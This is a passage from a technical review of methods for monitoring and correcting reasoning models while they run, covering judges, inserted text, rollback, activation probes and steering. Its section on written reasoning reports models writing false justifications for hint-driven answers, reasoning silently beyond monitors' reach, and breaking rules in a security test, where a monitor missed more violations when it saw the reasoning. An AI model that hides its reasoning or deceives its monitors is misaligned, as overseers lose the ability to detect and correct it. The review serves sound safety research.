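Here $c_0(q)$ is 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly without interventions, and $c_h(q)$ is 1 if it does so with interventions at threshold $h$. Each term is therefore 1 only when SOMA turns a right answer into a wrong one. The chosen threshold is the smallest of those, among 12 candidates, that do the least harm, because a smaller threshold ends runs sooner and saves more tokens.

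For overthinking in Qwen3-8B, this procedure picked 0.25, the lowest candidate. A single score of 56% after the reminder is then enough to end the reasoning, which is weak evidence that the behaviour has persisted. SOMA took over in 161 of the 200 practice runs, losing one right answer and gaining three. For unanswerable questions, the procedure picked 4, which requires three scores of about 80% in a row or one of at least 98%.

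These choices depend on very few cases, since each selected threshold harmed only one to three practice runs. Even with one harmed run in 200, the true rate could plausibly be above 2%. Unlike calibration with a binomial bound, this method gives no guarantee for new questions.

### What SOMA saved and what it broke

The next table shows accuracy on the overthinking tests without and with SOMA, and the change in the number of tokens the reasoning model generated. R1-Llama is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

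| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens | R1-Llama: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 95.2% → 95.5% | −42% | 91.2% → 90.8% | −25% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 96.2% → 94.8% | −46% | 90.8% → 90.4% | −20% |
| AIME (60) | 66.7% → 73.3% | −29% | 36.7% → 45.0% | −1% |
| AMC (40) | 95.0% → 90.0% | −37% | 87.5% → 92.5% | −24% |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | 56.6% → 60.1% | −17% | 36.9% → 41.4% | −5% |
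| All (2,117) | 91.0% → 91.3% | −36% | 84.4% → 84.8% | −16% |

The savings of 36% and 16% are real, but the accuracy figures are best read as showing no clear change. Each system attempted each question once, and the overall gain for Qwen3-8B is about six questions out of 2,117. The large gains on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, come from four questions for one model and five for the other. Accuracy fell in four of the ten cases, and SOMA lost the most answers, seven, on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. The token counts leave out the judge's work, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure the delay from its calls.

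SOMA raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined to answer from 70.5% to 87.2%, and the share that R1-Llama declined from 38.2% to 59.4%. Because the takeover writes the refusal itself, these gains mostly reflect how well the judge detects signs of a flawed question, not how often the model changed its own conclusion.

SOMA also made the models refuse more answerable questions. Qwen3-8B wrongly declined 8.0% of them, up from 2.4%, and its accuracy on them fell from 88.7% to 84.9%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours SOMA. If a correct refusal counts as much as a correct answer, and these rates hold, SOMA helps Qwen3-8B overall only when more than about 19% of questions are unanswerable. For R1-Llama, which was much worse at refusing, the break-even point is about 7%.

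One competing method reads the model's internal activations with a probe trained separately for each model. On Qwen3-8B, it reached almost the same refusal rate, 86.5%, while wrongly refusing only 5.0% of answerable questions. SOMA has the advantage of needing neither training nor access to activations.

One of the wrong refusals shows a weakness in the running total. The question gave a cubic polynomial divisible by $x - 3$ and asked what else it was divisible by. Qwen3-8B had already found the other factor, $3x^2 + 4$, but its reasoning also raised the possibility that a list of options was missing. After the reminder, the judge gave five scores between 0.66 and 0.72, which together pushed the total past 4. The controller thus treated five moderate scores as equivalent to one score of about 0.98. That would be correct if each score were based on new evidence, but the judge was reading much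 of the same text each time.

### Adding text to the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simpler approach that needs no judge. A monitor checks whether the text so far ends with a trigger string and, if it does, inserts a prepared sentence. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" in the middle. If the user wants an itinerary without commas, for example, the inserted sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

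The inserted sentences added 6.7 percentage points to the share of prompts on which the 32-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model followed every formatting instruction. In another test, the same model ignored stray instructions hidden in the data it was working on 34.8% of the time by default, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, and 66.4% with a reminder in both the prompt and the reasoning. Inserting the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests by about 40 percentage points, from a base below 20%.

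One explanation is that these models give more weight to their own recent text than to the prompt while reasoning. Their attention maps are consistent with this but don't prove it.

However, the main results all come from inserting the sentence at the very start of the reasoning. Nothing has gone wrong at that point, so the intervention amounts to a well-placed prompt. When the experimenters inserted the sentence in the middle or near the end, it had less effect. They suspect that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. This is a problem for online monitors, which can't act until there is something to detect.

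Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, choose the moment during the run. At the end of each paragraph, their controller measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If one token is a clear favourite, the model continues undisturbed. If the model is uncertain, the controller generates several candidate next steps. One begins with a phrase such as "Okay, moving on", another may begin with "Putting it together", and the model's natural continuation also stays in the running. The controller keeps the candidate with the highest value of

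$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(R).$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. $R$ measures how much the model's predictions change between its early layers and its last one, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of deeper reasoning. Norm puts the two on the same scale, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Using perplexity alone would tend to favour repetition, because repeated text is very predictable.

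On six mathematics and science benchmarks, the method cut the reasoning of four models to between 40% and 50% of its usual length, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Generating the rejected candidates takes compute, so the method saves less compute than the shorter reasoning suggests.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing how to intervene each time worked better than following a fixed pattern, such as always pushing the model forward. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 93.4% with the flexible method, 92.0% with no intervention, and between 89.6% and 92.2% with the three fixed patterns. The fixed patterns did worst on hard problems.

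Their case for cutting back on checking is weaker. They found that Qwen3-8B wrote 12.5 times as many checking steps on MATH-500 problems it got wrong as on those it got right, and concluded that too much checking is harmful. But hard problems lead to both more checking and more errors, so the comparison doesn't show that the checking did any harm.

### Rewriting what the model has already written

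Adding a sentence leaves the mistake in the text, where it can still mislead the model. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, remove it with rules that an expert writes in advance. Each rule has a trigger, a stretch of text it applies to, and one of three edits:

- It can replace a passage with an approved one.
- It can roll back a short way, generate alternatives, reject those that break the rule and keep the most probable of the rest.
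- It can add a required sentence after the trigger.

If a rule offers several approved wordings, the controller uses the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then recomputes the model's stored calculations from the first changed token, and generation continues as if the model had written the edited text.

They tested this on sudden hearing loss, which needs prompt steroid treatment if the inner ear or its nerve is damaged, but not if the ear is blocked. Doctors tell the two apart partly by holding a tuning fork to the patient's head. If the sound seems louder in the good ear, the cause is not a blockage in the bad ear. The medical model Meditron3-8B often concluded that there was a blockage anyway, and the rules rejected that step.

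| Method | Nerve damage: right decision on steroids | Blockage: right decision on steroids |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning with all three edits | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Each percentage is based on 1,000 cases. One of the rules adds that nerve damage needs urgent treatment, which nearly gives away the answer. But the model also did better on the blockage cases, where it would have done worse if the rules had simply pushed it towards steroids. In the nerve-damage cases, the edits fixed 610 of the 749 answers that the model had got wrong and made 26 of the 251 right answers wrong.

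The edits worked far better together than separately. On the nerve-damage cases, replacing and adding text raised the score from 25.1% to 33.7%, and rolling back raised it to 40.3%. Using all three raised it to 83.5%.

The results cover one narrow decision that the rules targeted, in artificial cases built from templates. The controller also had to intervene often, making an average of 17 edits per nerve-damage case, and these runs took 2.8 times as long. In some runs, the model kept returning to its initial diagnosis. In one, the controller rewrote the opening three times before the model stopped beginning with "the most likely diagnosis". In another, the model continued from a neutral opening but misread the tuning-fork test a few lines later. This fits the finding that late insertions have less effect, since removing the words does not remove the model's tendency to write them again.

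### Rolling back without a diagnosis

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that checks overlapping windows of 64 tokens for repeated phrases and for unusual or changing uncertainty, without interpreting the text. It compares each window with windows from the same part of successful runs and combines the evidence across windows in a cumulative sum. When it raises an alarm, it estimates where the trouble began, returns the run to a point at least 64 tokens earlier and generates again. The second attempt uses a lower temperature (which makes sampling less random), a penalty on repeated words and a ban on the phrases that caused the alarm.

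The controller was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter, with three runs of each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, and the runs used 5% more tokens. The controller intervened in 339 of the 1,500 runs, turning 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones. The other 258 interventions didn't change whether the answer was right. Rolling back at random points did not help, so the timing seems to matter, although the random version intervened less than half as often.

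On the harder problems of Omni-MATH, the gain disappeared, with accuracy going from 16.67% to 16.60%. One reason is that the controller rarely acted. Ettifouri and colleagues had again set its threshold to flag about 5% of successful runs. This quadrupled the threshold, presumably because successful solutions to hard problems also contain a lot of repetition and uncertainty. When the controller did intervene, it changed whether the answer was right only 7% of the time (5 out of 69), compared with 24% on MATH-500. A second attempt can help a model get out of a loop, but it won't help much if the model doesn't know how to solve the problem.

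Ettifouri and colleagues also tried parts of the method separately, running each MATH-500 problem once.

| Method | Problems solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 276 |
| Full method | 281 |
| Rollback only | 270 |
| Rollback and lower temperature | 274 |
| Rollback and ban on suspect phrases | 277 |
| Rollback and repetition penalty | 261 |
| Full method, always rolling back 1,024 tokens | 284 |

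Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the repetition penalty, used with rollback and without the other two changes, clearly did worse than the full method. This may be because correct mathematics has to repeat symbols and numbers. Rolling back a fixed distance worked at least as well as estimating where the trouble began.

The much simpler method of running each problem five times and taking the most common answer did far better, solving 350 problems, but it used nearly five times as many tokens as the full method.

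### Wording the correction and leaving a way back

SOMA's reminders are questions or suggestions, and the model can continue without following them. On a subset of the unanswerable questions, reminders alone raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 72% to 74% and lowered R1-Llama's from 36% to 32%. In one run, R1-Llama was asked for the longest piece of a pole cut into "many" pieces. After the reminder, it reasoned that "many" could mean two and carried on. Adding takeovers brought the refusal rates to 92% for Qwen3-8B and 60% for R1-Llama, and takeovers alone gave similar rates of 89% and 61%. Reminders helped more with overthinking, shortening reasoning by 16% on Qwen3-8B and 3% on R1-Llama without lowering accuracy.

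These experiments don't establish that commands work better than questions, because none of them gave the same model the same advice in both forms. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* made the closest comparison and found that a first-person sentence ("I am…") and a second-person one ("You are…") had about the same effect. Length mattered more, with longer safety instructions producing more refusals of unsafe requests but also of harmless ones.

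Corrections also differ in how much information they give the model. In the bakery problem, a monitor could insert "Wait" after step 3, or "180 ÷ 6 is 30, not 36". A process reward model gives only a score, so it can support only the first kind of correction. The checker in *Beyond Content Safety* quotes the faulty words and explains the error, which would be enough for the second kind, but the system uses the verdict only to halt the model. SOMA falls in between, since its reminder names a general habit but not the missing last term.

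Prompting a model to check its work without identifying an error has mixed results. When Yang and colleagues added a candidate step that began by checking the work, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 75.8% to 74.9%. A similar change raised another model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 58.3% to 59.1%. Answer Engineering gave the model the most specific corrections and produced by far the largest improvement, but its rules came from experts who knew the right procedure. A monitor that has to diagnose errors itself will sometimes insert a false diagnosis.

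Final interventions do the most damage when the model is about to correct itself. While looking for the eighth term of a geometric sequence, R1-Llama simplified a fraction incorrectly and got 81/625. It then started to check the result. The judge correctly classified this as rechecking without a specific concern, and SOMA forced the model to answer 81/625. When the same run was allowed to continue, it found the inconsistency almost immediately and ended with the correct answer, 243/625. The judge's score would have dropped to 0.19 at the next pause, so waiting for one more score below 0.5 would have prevented the error.

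Ending early is also riskier on hard problems. When Yang and colleagues included a candidate step that went straight to the final answer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at about 95% on grade-school arithmetic but fell from 58.6% to 46.5% on graduate-level science questions.

Rollback lets the model try again, but the controller discards the old continuation, which led to the right answer in 28 of the MATH-500 runs. A system could instead keep both continuations and compare them before choosing. Yang and colleagues do this one step at a time by keeping the model's natural continuation among the candidates, so a false alarm need not change anything.

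## Reading and steering the model's internal activations

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a fault only if the fault leaves a trace in the text, and the text can omit what produced the answer. Whoever runs the model can also check its internal activations for evidence of faults, and can change those activations while the model generates.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. In a common test, they plant a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran this test in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded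 models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

These percentages may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

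A monitor needs text that reveals the fault, even if that text isn't perfectly faithful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring monitorability*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, measures it by multiplying the detection rate by the share of fault-free runs that raise no alarm. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.81. One that flags runs at random has an expected score of at most 0.25.

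AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks to estimate a range of roughly 8 minutes to an hour, and gives AISI's estimate as 30 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is large on any of these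 estimates.

Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when told to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of both trends. Models that predicted text better after pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) were better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor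 through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because the aim of pretraining is to improve text prediction.

Seeing a model's written reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules, and 51% when it also received the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the difference, and other studies have found that written reasoning exposes problems that a record of actions alone does not. Still, a plausible explanation can presumably mislead a monitor as it can a person.

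### Predicting an unsafe answer from unfinished reasoning

A linear probe is about the simplest way to read activations. If $h$ is the list of numbers from one layer at one token, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

which means that it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse or comply with a harmful request. They used open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and science. Such fine-tuning tends to make models less likely to refuse, so these models often complied.

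For each request, they let the model reason, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they had the model answer immediately, and an automatic judge labelled the answer safe or unsafe. This gave every prefix its own label instead of copying one label across the whole reply. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of the latest sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

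The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for s1.1-7B, one of the smaller models, after 500 tokens of reasoning. Chan and colleagues treated a safe answer as the positive class, so the scores measure how well each monitor picked out refusals, which were a minority.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
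| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmful-text classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also did better than seven computer science graduate students on a sample of 60 cases. Students who studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who saw none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

The probe's advantage was smaller on other models. On R1-Llama-8B, the probe scored 58.0 and the best text classifier 52.4. But the text classifier scored 61.1 to the probe's 54.2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

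Chan and colleagues attribute the probe's success to unfaithful reasoning. In one of their examples, the model writes that the task is illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gives the instructions anyway. But much of the reasoning contains arguments both for and against complying, so it may not show whether the model will comply. The probe reads the activations from which the model is about to compute its answer, which gives it an advantage even if the reasoning is faithful.

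Online monitoring depends on how early the prediction works. The F1 score rose roughly linearly from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that about half of the reasoning is enough for a reliable prediction. That seems optimistic, since the score at the halfway point would be only about 64. The starting score of 50 is well above guessing, which suggests that some of the signal comes from the request rather than the reasoning.

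They also tested how far ahead a probe could predict. Given 30 to 40 sentences, probes still reached an F1 between 50 and 60 when predicting an answer 50 sentences later. Given five or fewer, their F1 fell to between 35 and 40. Probes trained only to judge the model's immediate answer predicted later answers better than probes trained to predict ahead, probably because the model often settles on an answer early and doesn't change it, much as Scalena and colleagues found for answers to other questions.

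### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

Chan's probe makes one prediction about an answer before the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token to detect made-up names, dates and citations in long factual replies. They chose these items, which they call entities, because each one occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may span a whole sentence and a monitor can't check it until the sentence ends.

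The training data came from asking models for replies full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The last two labels both counted as invented. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. These labelling mistakes affect the test data as well as the training data, so the probes' scores are approximate.

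An invented entity usually contains some innocent tokens. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, only the final digits are at fault. The training loss allows for this:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predicting probability $p$ when the true label is $y$. The first sum covers single tokens and gives those inside an entity ten times the usual weight. The second covers whole entities and uses only the highest token score in each, so it is small when every invented entity has at least one high-scoring token and real entities have none. The value of $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, as in Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

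Obeso and colleagues tested a plain linear probe and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They mainly compared these probes with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate.

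| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical replies | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained only on invented entities. They may have picked up a more general sign of model uncertainty. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, though, semantic entropy matched the linear probe on mathematics.

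The false alarm rates here apply to each entity, not each reply, so false alarms add up in long replies. At a 10% rate, a reply with 30 genuine names and dates would have three false alarms on average. If one entity in ten is invented and the detector catches 72% of those, only about 44% of the entities it flags will be invented. That could be acceptable for highlighting doubtful words for readers to check, but not for stopping the reply.

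Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stopped the model on short factual questions and replaced its answer with an admission of ignorance as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the system, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing made-up answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

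The probes are also weak at detecting false relations between real things, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Unlike linear probes, LoRA adapters have the drawback of altering the model that writes the text. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing any change in the model's predictions. With a suitable penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model kept an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge preferred its replies to the original model's 52.8% of the time, so the writing did not seem to get worse.

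### The path of correct solutions

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used activations to both judge and correct reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and begin each step with a marker such as "Step 1:". They recorded the activations just before each marker and just before the final answer.

Snapshots of the model's activations occupy different regions depending on the step. A linear classifier usually predicted the next step with over 90% accuracy. Classifiers trained on solutions with a fixed layout still reached 83% to 93% when the layout was unrestricted, so the activations seem to track progress through the problem.

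Between the first two snapshots, the activations moved almost the same average distance in right solutions (170.1) as in wrong ones (169.8). The gap opened between the last step and the answer, when the activations moved 115.0 in right solutions and 101.6 in wrong ones.

A classifier trained on these movements shows the same pattern. It predicted whether the answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.83 (0.87 at the best layer) using features from the end of the solution, but only about 0.63 using features from the first two steps. Counting the steps in the finished solution gave 0.65, so the early activations contained very little useful information. The late activations contained information beyond solution length, since the AUROC stayed at about 0.85 when Sun and colleagues compared solutions of similar length.

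The best features include the snapshot taken just before the answer, after the model has finished reasoning. A monitor that relies on them can hold back a wrong answer but can't prevent the mistake that caused it. If these simpler problems resemble the competition mathematics that Zhu and colleagues studied, where most failures began early, the classifier is detecting the consequences of errors the model made several steps earlier.

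The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on the harder problems of MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 0.60 on GSM8K problems without the prescribed layout. The last result is the most worrying because only the format had changed. A designer would have to retrain the classifier for each setting.

### Intervening only when the classifier expects failure

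Sun and colleagues first used the classifier to decide when to apply simple corrections. When the model was about to give its answer, they either inserted text that prompted further work or steered the activations. The steering vector came from the average difference between the snapshot before the answer and the snapshots before the steps:

$$s = \mathbb{E}_k\left[h_{\text{answer}} - h_{\text{step }k}\right].$$

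Adding a multiple of $s$ to the activations moves the model towards finishing, and subtracting it encourages more reasoning. The intervention subtracted a small multiple, 0.05. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from intervening on every problem and from intervening only on those the classifier flagged.

| Intervention before the answer | Every problem | Flagged problems only |
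|---|---|---|
| Insert another "Step" marker | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert a request to double-check step by step | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait" and a promise to check | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm" and a promise to think carefully | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer the middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

Intervening only on flagged problems prevented most of the damage, but the insertions beginning with "Wait" and "Hmm" still lowered accuracy, by about nine and eight problems out of 1,319 respectively. The gains of up to 35 points that Sun and colleagues emphasise are relative to intervening every time, and they come from not harming answers that were already right. The method with the largest gain still did worse than not intervening at all.

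The classifier flagged 12.3% of the problems, or about 162. The model had got 90 of these wrong, so the classifier's precision was about 56%. Inserting another "Step" marker fixed 26 of the 90 errors but made 14 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 problems, which is the 0.91 points in the table. The other 64 errors would have remained even with a perfect classifier, because this correction couldn't fix them.

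### Steering back towards the mean path

The more ambitious method compares a run with correct solutions at every step. Sun and colleagues took the snapshots from correct solutions in the training data and compressed them to a small number of dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. If $z_j$ is a compressed snapshot at step $j$, the mean path is the average at each step,

$$\mu_j = \mathbb{E}[z_j],$$

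and a second statistic, $\sigma_j$, records how much correct solutions normally vary around it. For a new run, the monitor calculates a local and a cumulative deviation:

$$\delta_j = \lVert z_j - \mu_j \rVert, \qquad D_j = \sum_{i<j} \delta_i.$$

If either one exceeds its threshold for that step, the monitor steers the model by moving its activations towards $\mu_j$ along the main directions only. The model then writes the next step from the altered activations. The monitor can steer several times in a run.

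In an invented example with two dimensions, the mean at step 4 is (2, 1) and the current run is at (5, 5), so the local deviation is 5. If the local threshold is 4, the monitor steers, and a correction that covers a quarter of the distance moves the run to (4.25, 4), 3.75 from the mean. Another run might deviate by 3 at each of the first three steps, never crossing the local threshold. Its cumulative deviation at step 4 is 9, so a cumulative threshold of 8 would catch it.

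Unlike the total in the cumulative sum rule, $D_j$ never falls, so even a sound run builds up a large total if it is long enough. This is one reason to set a separate threshold at each step. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out data to balance catching wrong solutions against disturbing right ones. This is a weaker safeguard than calibration methods that guarantee a maximum false alarm rate.

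They published the results as percentages for problems of each length, and the counts in this table follow from those percentages.

| Steps in the original solution | Problems | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 96.0% → 96.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 311 | 89.7% → 89.7% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 333 | 85.9% → 84.7% | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 235 | 82.1% → 82.1% | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 171 | 75.4% → 83.0% | 14 | 1 |
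| 7 | 65 | 67.7% → 75.4% | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 31 | 77.4% → 74.2% | 1 | 2 |

With steering, accuracy rose by 7.6 points on six-step problems and 7.7 on seven-step ones, but did not improve on shorter ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering works best on long, error-prone reasoning. The six-step result is unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-step gain comes from only five problems, however, and accuracy on eight-step problems fell by one.

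On problems with up to five steps, steering fixed 28 errors and spoiled 32 right answers. It changed many answers without improving accuracy overall, which doesn't seem to fit their explanation that the model already follows a stable path on shorter problems, leaving steering little to add. Across all seven groups, steering fixed 49 errors and spoiled 36 right answers, a net gain of 13 problems in 1,245, or about one percentage point. This is only slightly better than the much simpler steering in the previous table.

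The gains on long problems came from steering at any step where the run strayed, so a monitor that waits until the sixth step to start steering might lose some of those gains.

It's unclear why steering towards an average would fix errors. The mean path combines thousands of different problems, so it can't contain a fact specific to one of them, such as 180 ÷ 6 = 30. It probably represents how far along a correct solution should be at each point. Steering might therefore help a model that is losing track of its reasoning or finishing too soon, but it probably can't correct an arithmetic mistake. The mean is also a poor standard when there are two good routes to the answer, because it may lie between them, where no correct solution goes.

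Steering too strongly degrades the model's output. When Sun and colleagues used the vector $s$ to control the length of the reasoning, multiples of up to about 0.4 changed accuracy by around one point. Beyond 0.8, the model wrote the same step over and over.

All of these results come from one family of 8-billion-parameter models. The only sign that the steering itself carries over to another dataset is that subtracting $s$, calculated from GSM8K, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems out of 500.

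### Other triggers and other actions

Three related systems also monitor a model's internals but differ in what triggers them and how they respond. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) looks for an abrupt change of direction in one layer's activations from one token to the next. Because such a change can be harmless, it acts only if the model is also uncertain about its next token. It then rolls the text back to an earlier point and adds a steering vector, meant to keep the model from repeating its mistake, before the model continues. Removing the suspect text is an advantage over Sun's method, which leaves the earlier steps in place for the model to read again.

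*NeuReasoner* (2026) monitors selected neurons whose activity fluctuates in characteristic ways when reasoning fails. Small classifiers use these patterns to detect errors within a step, stalling between steps, and overthinking. When one detects a failure, the system adds a special token to the text, prompting the model to correct itself. This can give the model a more specific instruction than shifting its activations towards an average, but it requires first fine-tuning the model to respond to the token.

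*MONICA* (2025) has a narrower target, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It scores each reasoning step for drift towards the user's view and suppresses the tendency whenever the score passes a threshold, so it detects and corrects the same behaviour. Sun's monitor does not match its correction to the problem, since a run can be far from the mean path for many reasons and gets the same kind of correction for all of them. However, a sycophancy monitor will do nothing about an ordinary calculation error.

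### From a probe score to a working alarm

Gao's tests on AgentDojo showed that a probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Sun's classifier had an AUROC of up to 0.87, yet the model had correctly solved nearly half of the problems the classifier flagged. Before relying on a probe, an operator needs to set the threshold, test the probe on complete new runs from the intended use, and count how many sound runs it interrupts.

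None of the three main studies quite does this. Chan and colleagues tested their probe only on harmful requests, so their results don't show how often it would flag an answer to an ordinary question. They also scored prefixes one at a time, whereas a live monitor would check after every sentence. Obeso and colleagues counted false alarms per entity in long replies. Sun and colleagues came closest because they measured what happened to the answers, but they used problems very similar to the training data.

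A high score also doesn't show what the probe has detected. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may rely on something correlated with the model's compliance rather than its cause. If the probe has partly learned the topic of the request or the layout of the text, it will fail when those change, as Sun's classifier did when the model stopped writing "Step".

All of these methods require access to the model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs, which developers have for their own models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, ahead of models that review the reasoning and tool use. Anthropic and Google use probes to screen for harmful content. A company that uses one of these models through a paid service normally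 receives only text, so it can't train a probe on the model or steer it.

A customer without access to a closed model's activations could partly work around this by passing its output through an open model and reading that model's activations, though this would not allow steering. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model could detect invented entities in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on text from the model it was attached to. This method takes extra computation, and a small open model may lack the knowledge needed to recognise an obscure name as real. It also loses the main benefit of reading activations, which is access to information inside the closed model that does not appear in its text.

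## Monitoring agents between one action and the next

A company that runs an agent on a closed model can see every action the agent proposes, even without access to the model's activations. The model only writes a request, such as a shell command or a call to an email service, and a separate program executes it. A monitor between the two can inspect each action before it takes effect.

### Why check before the action

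A chatbot's wrong answer does little damage if the user notices and discards it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's mistake can outlast the conversation, and that an irreversible action early in a task limits which corrections are possible later.

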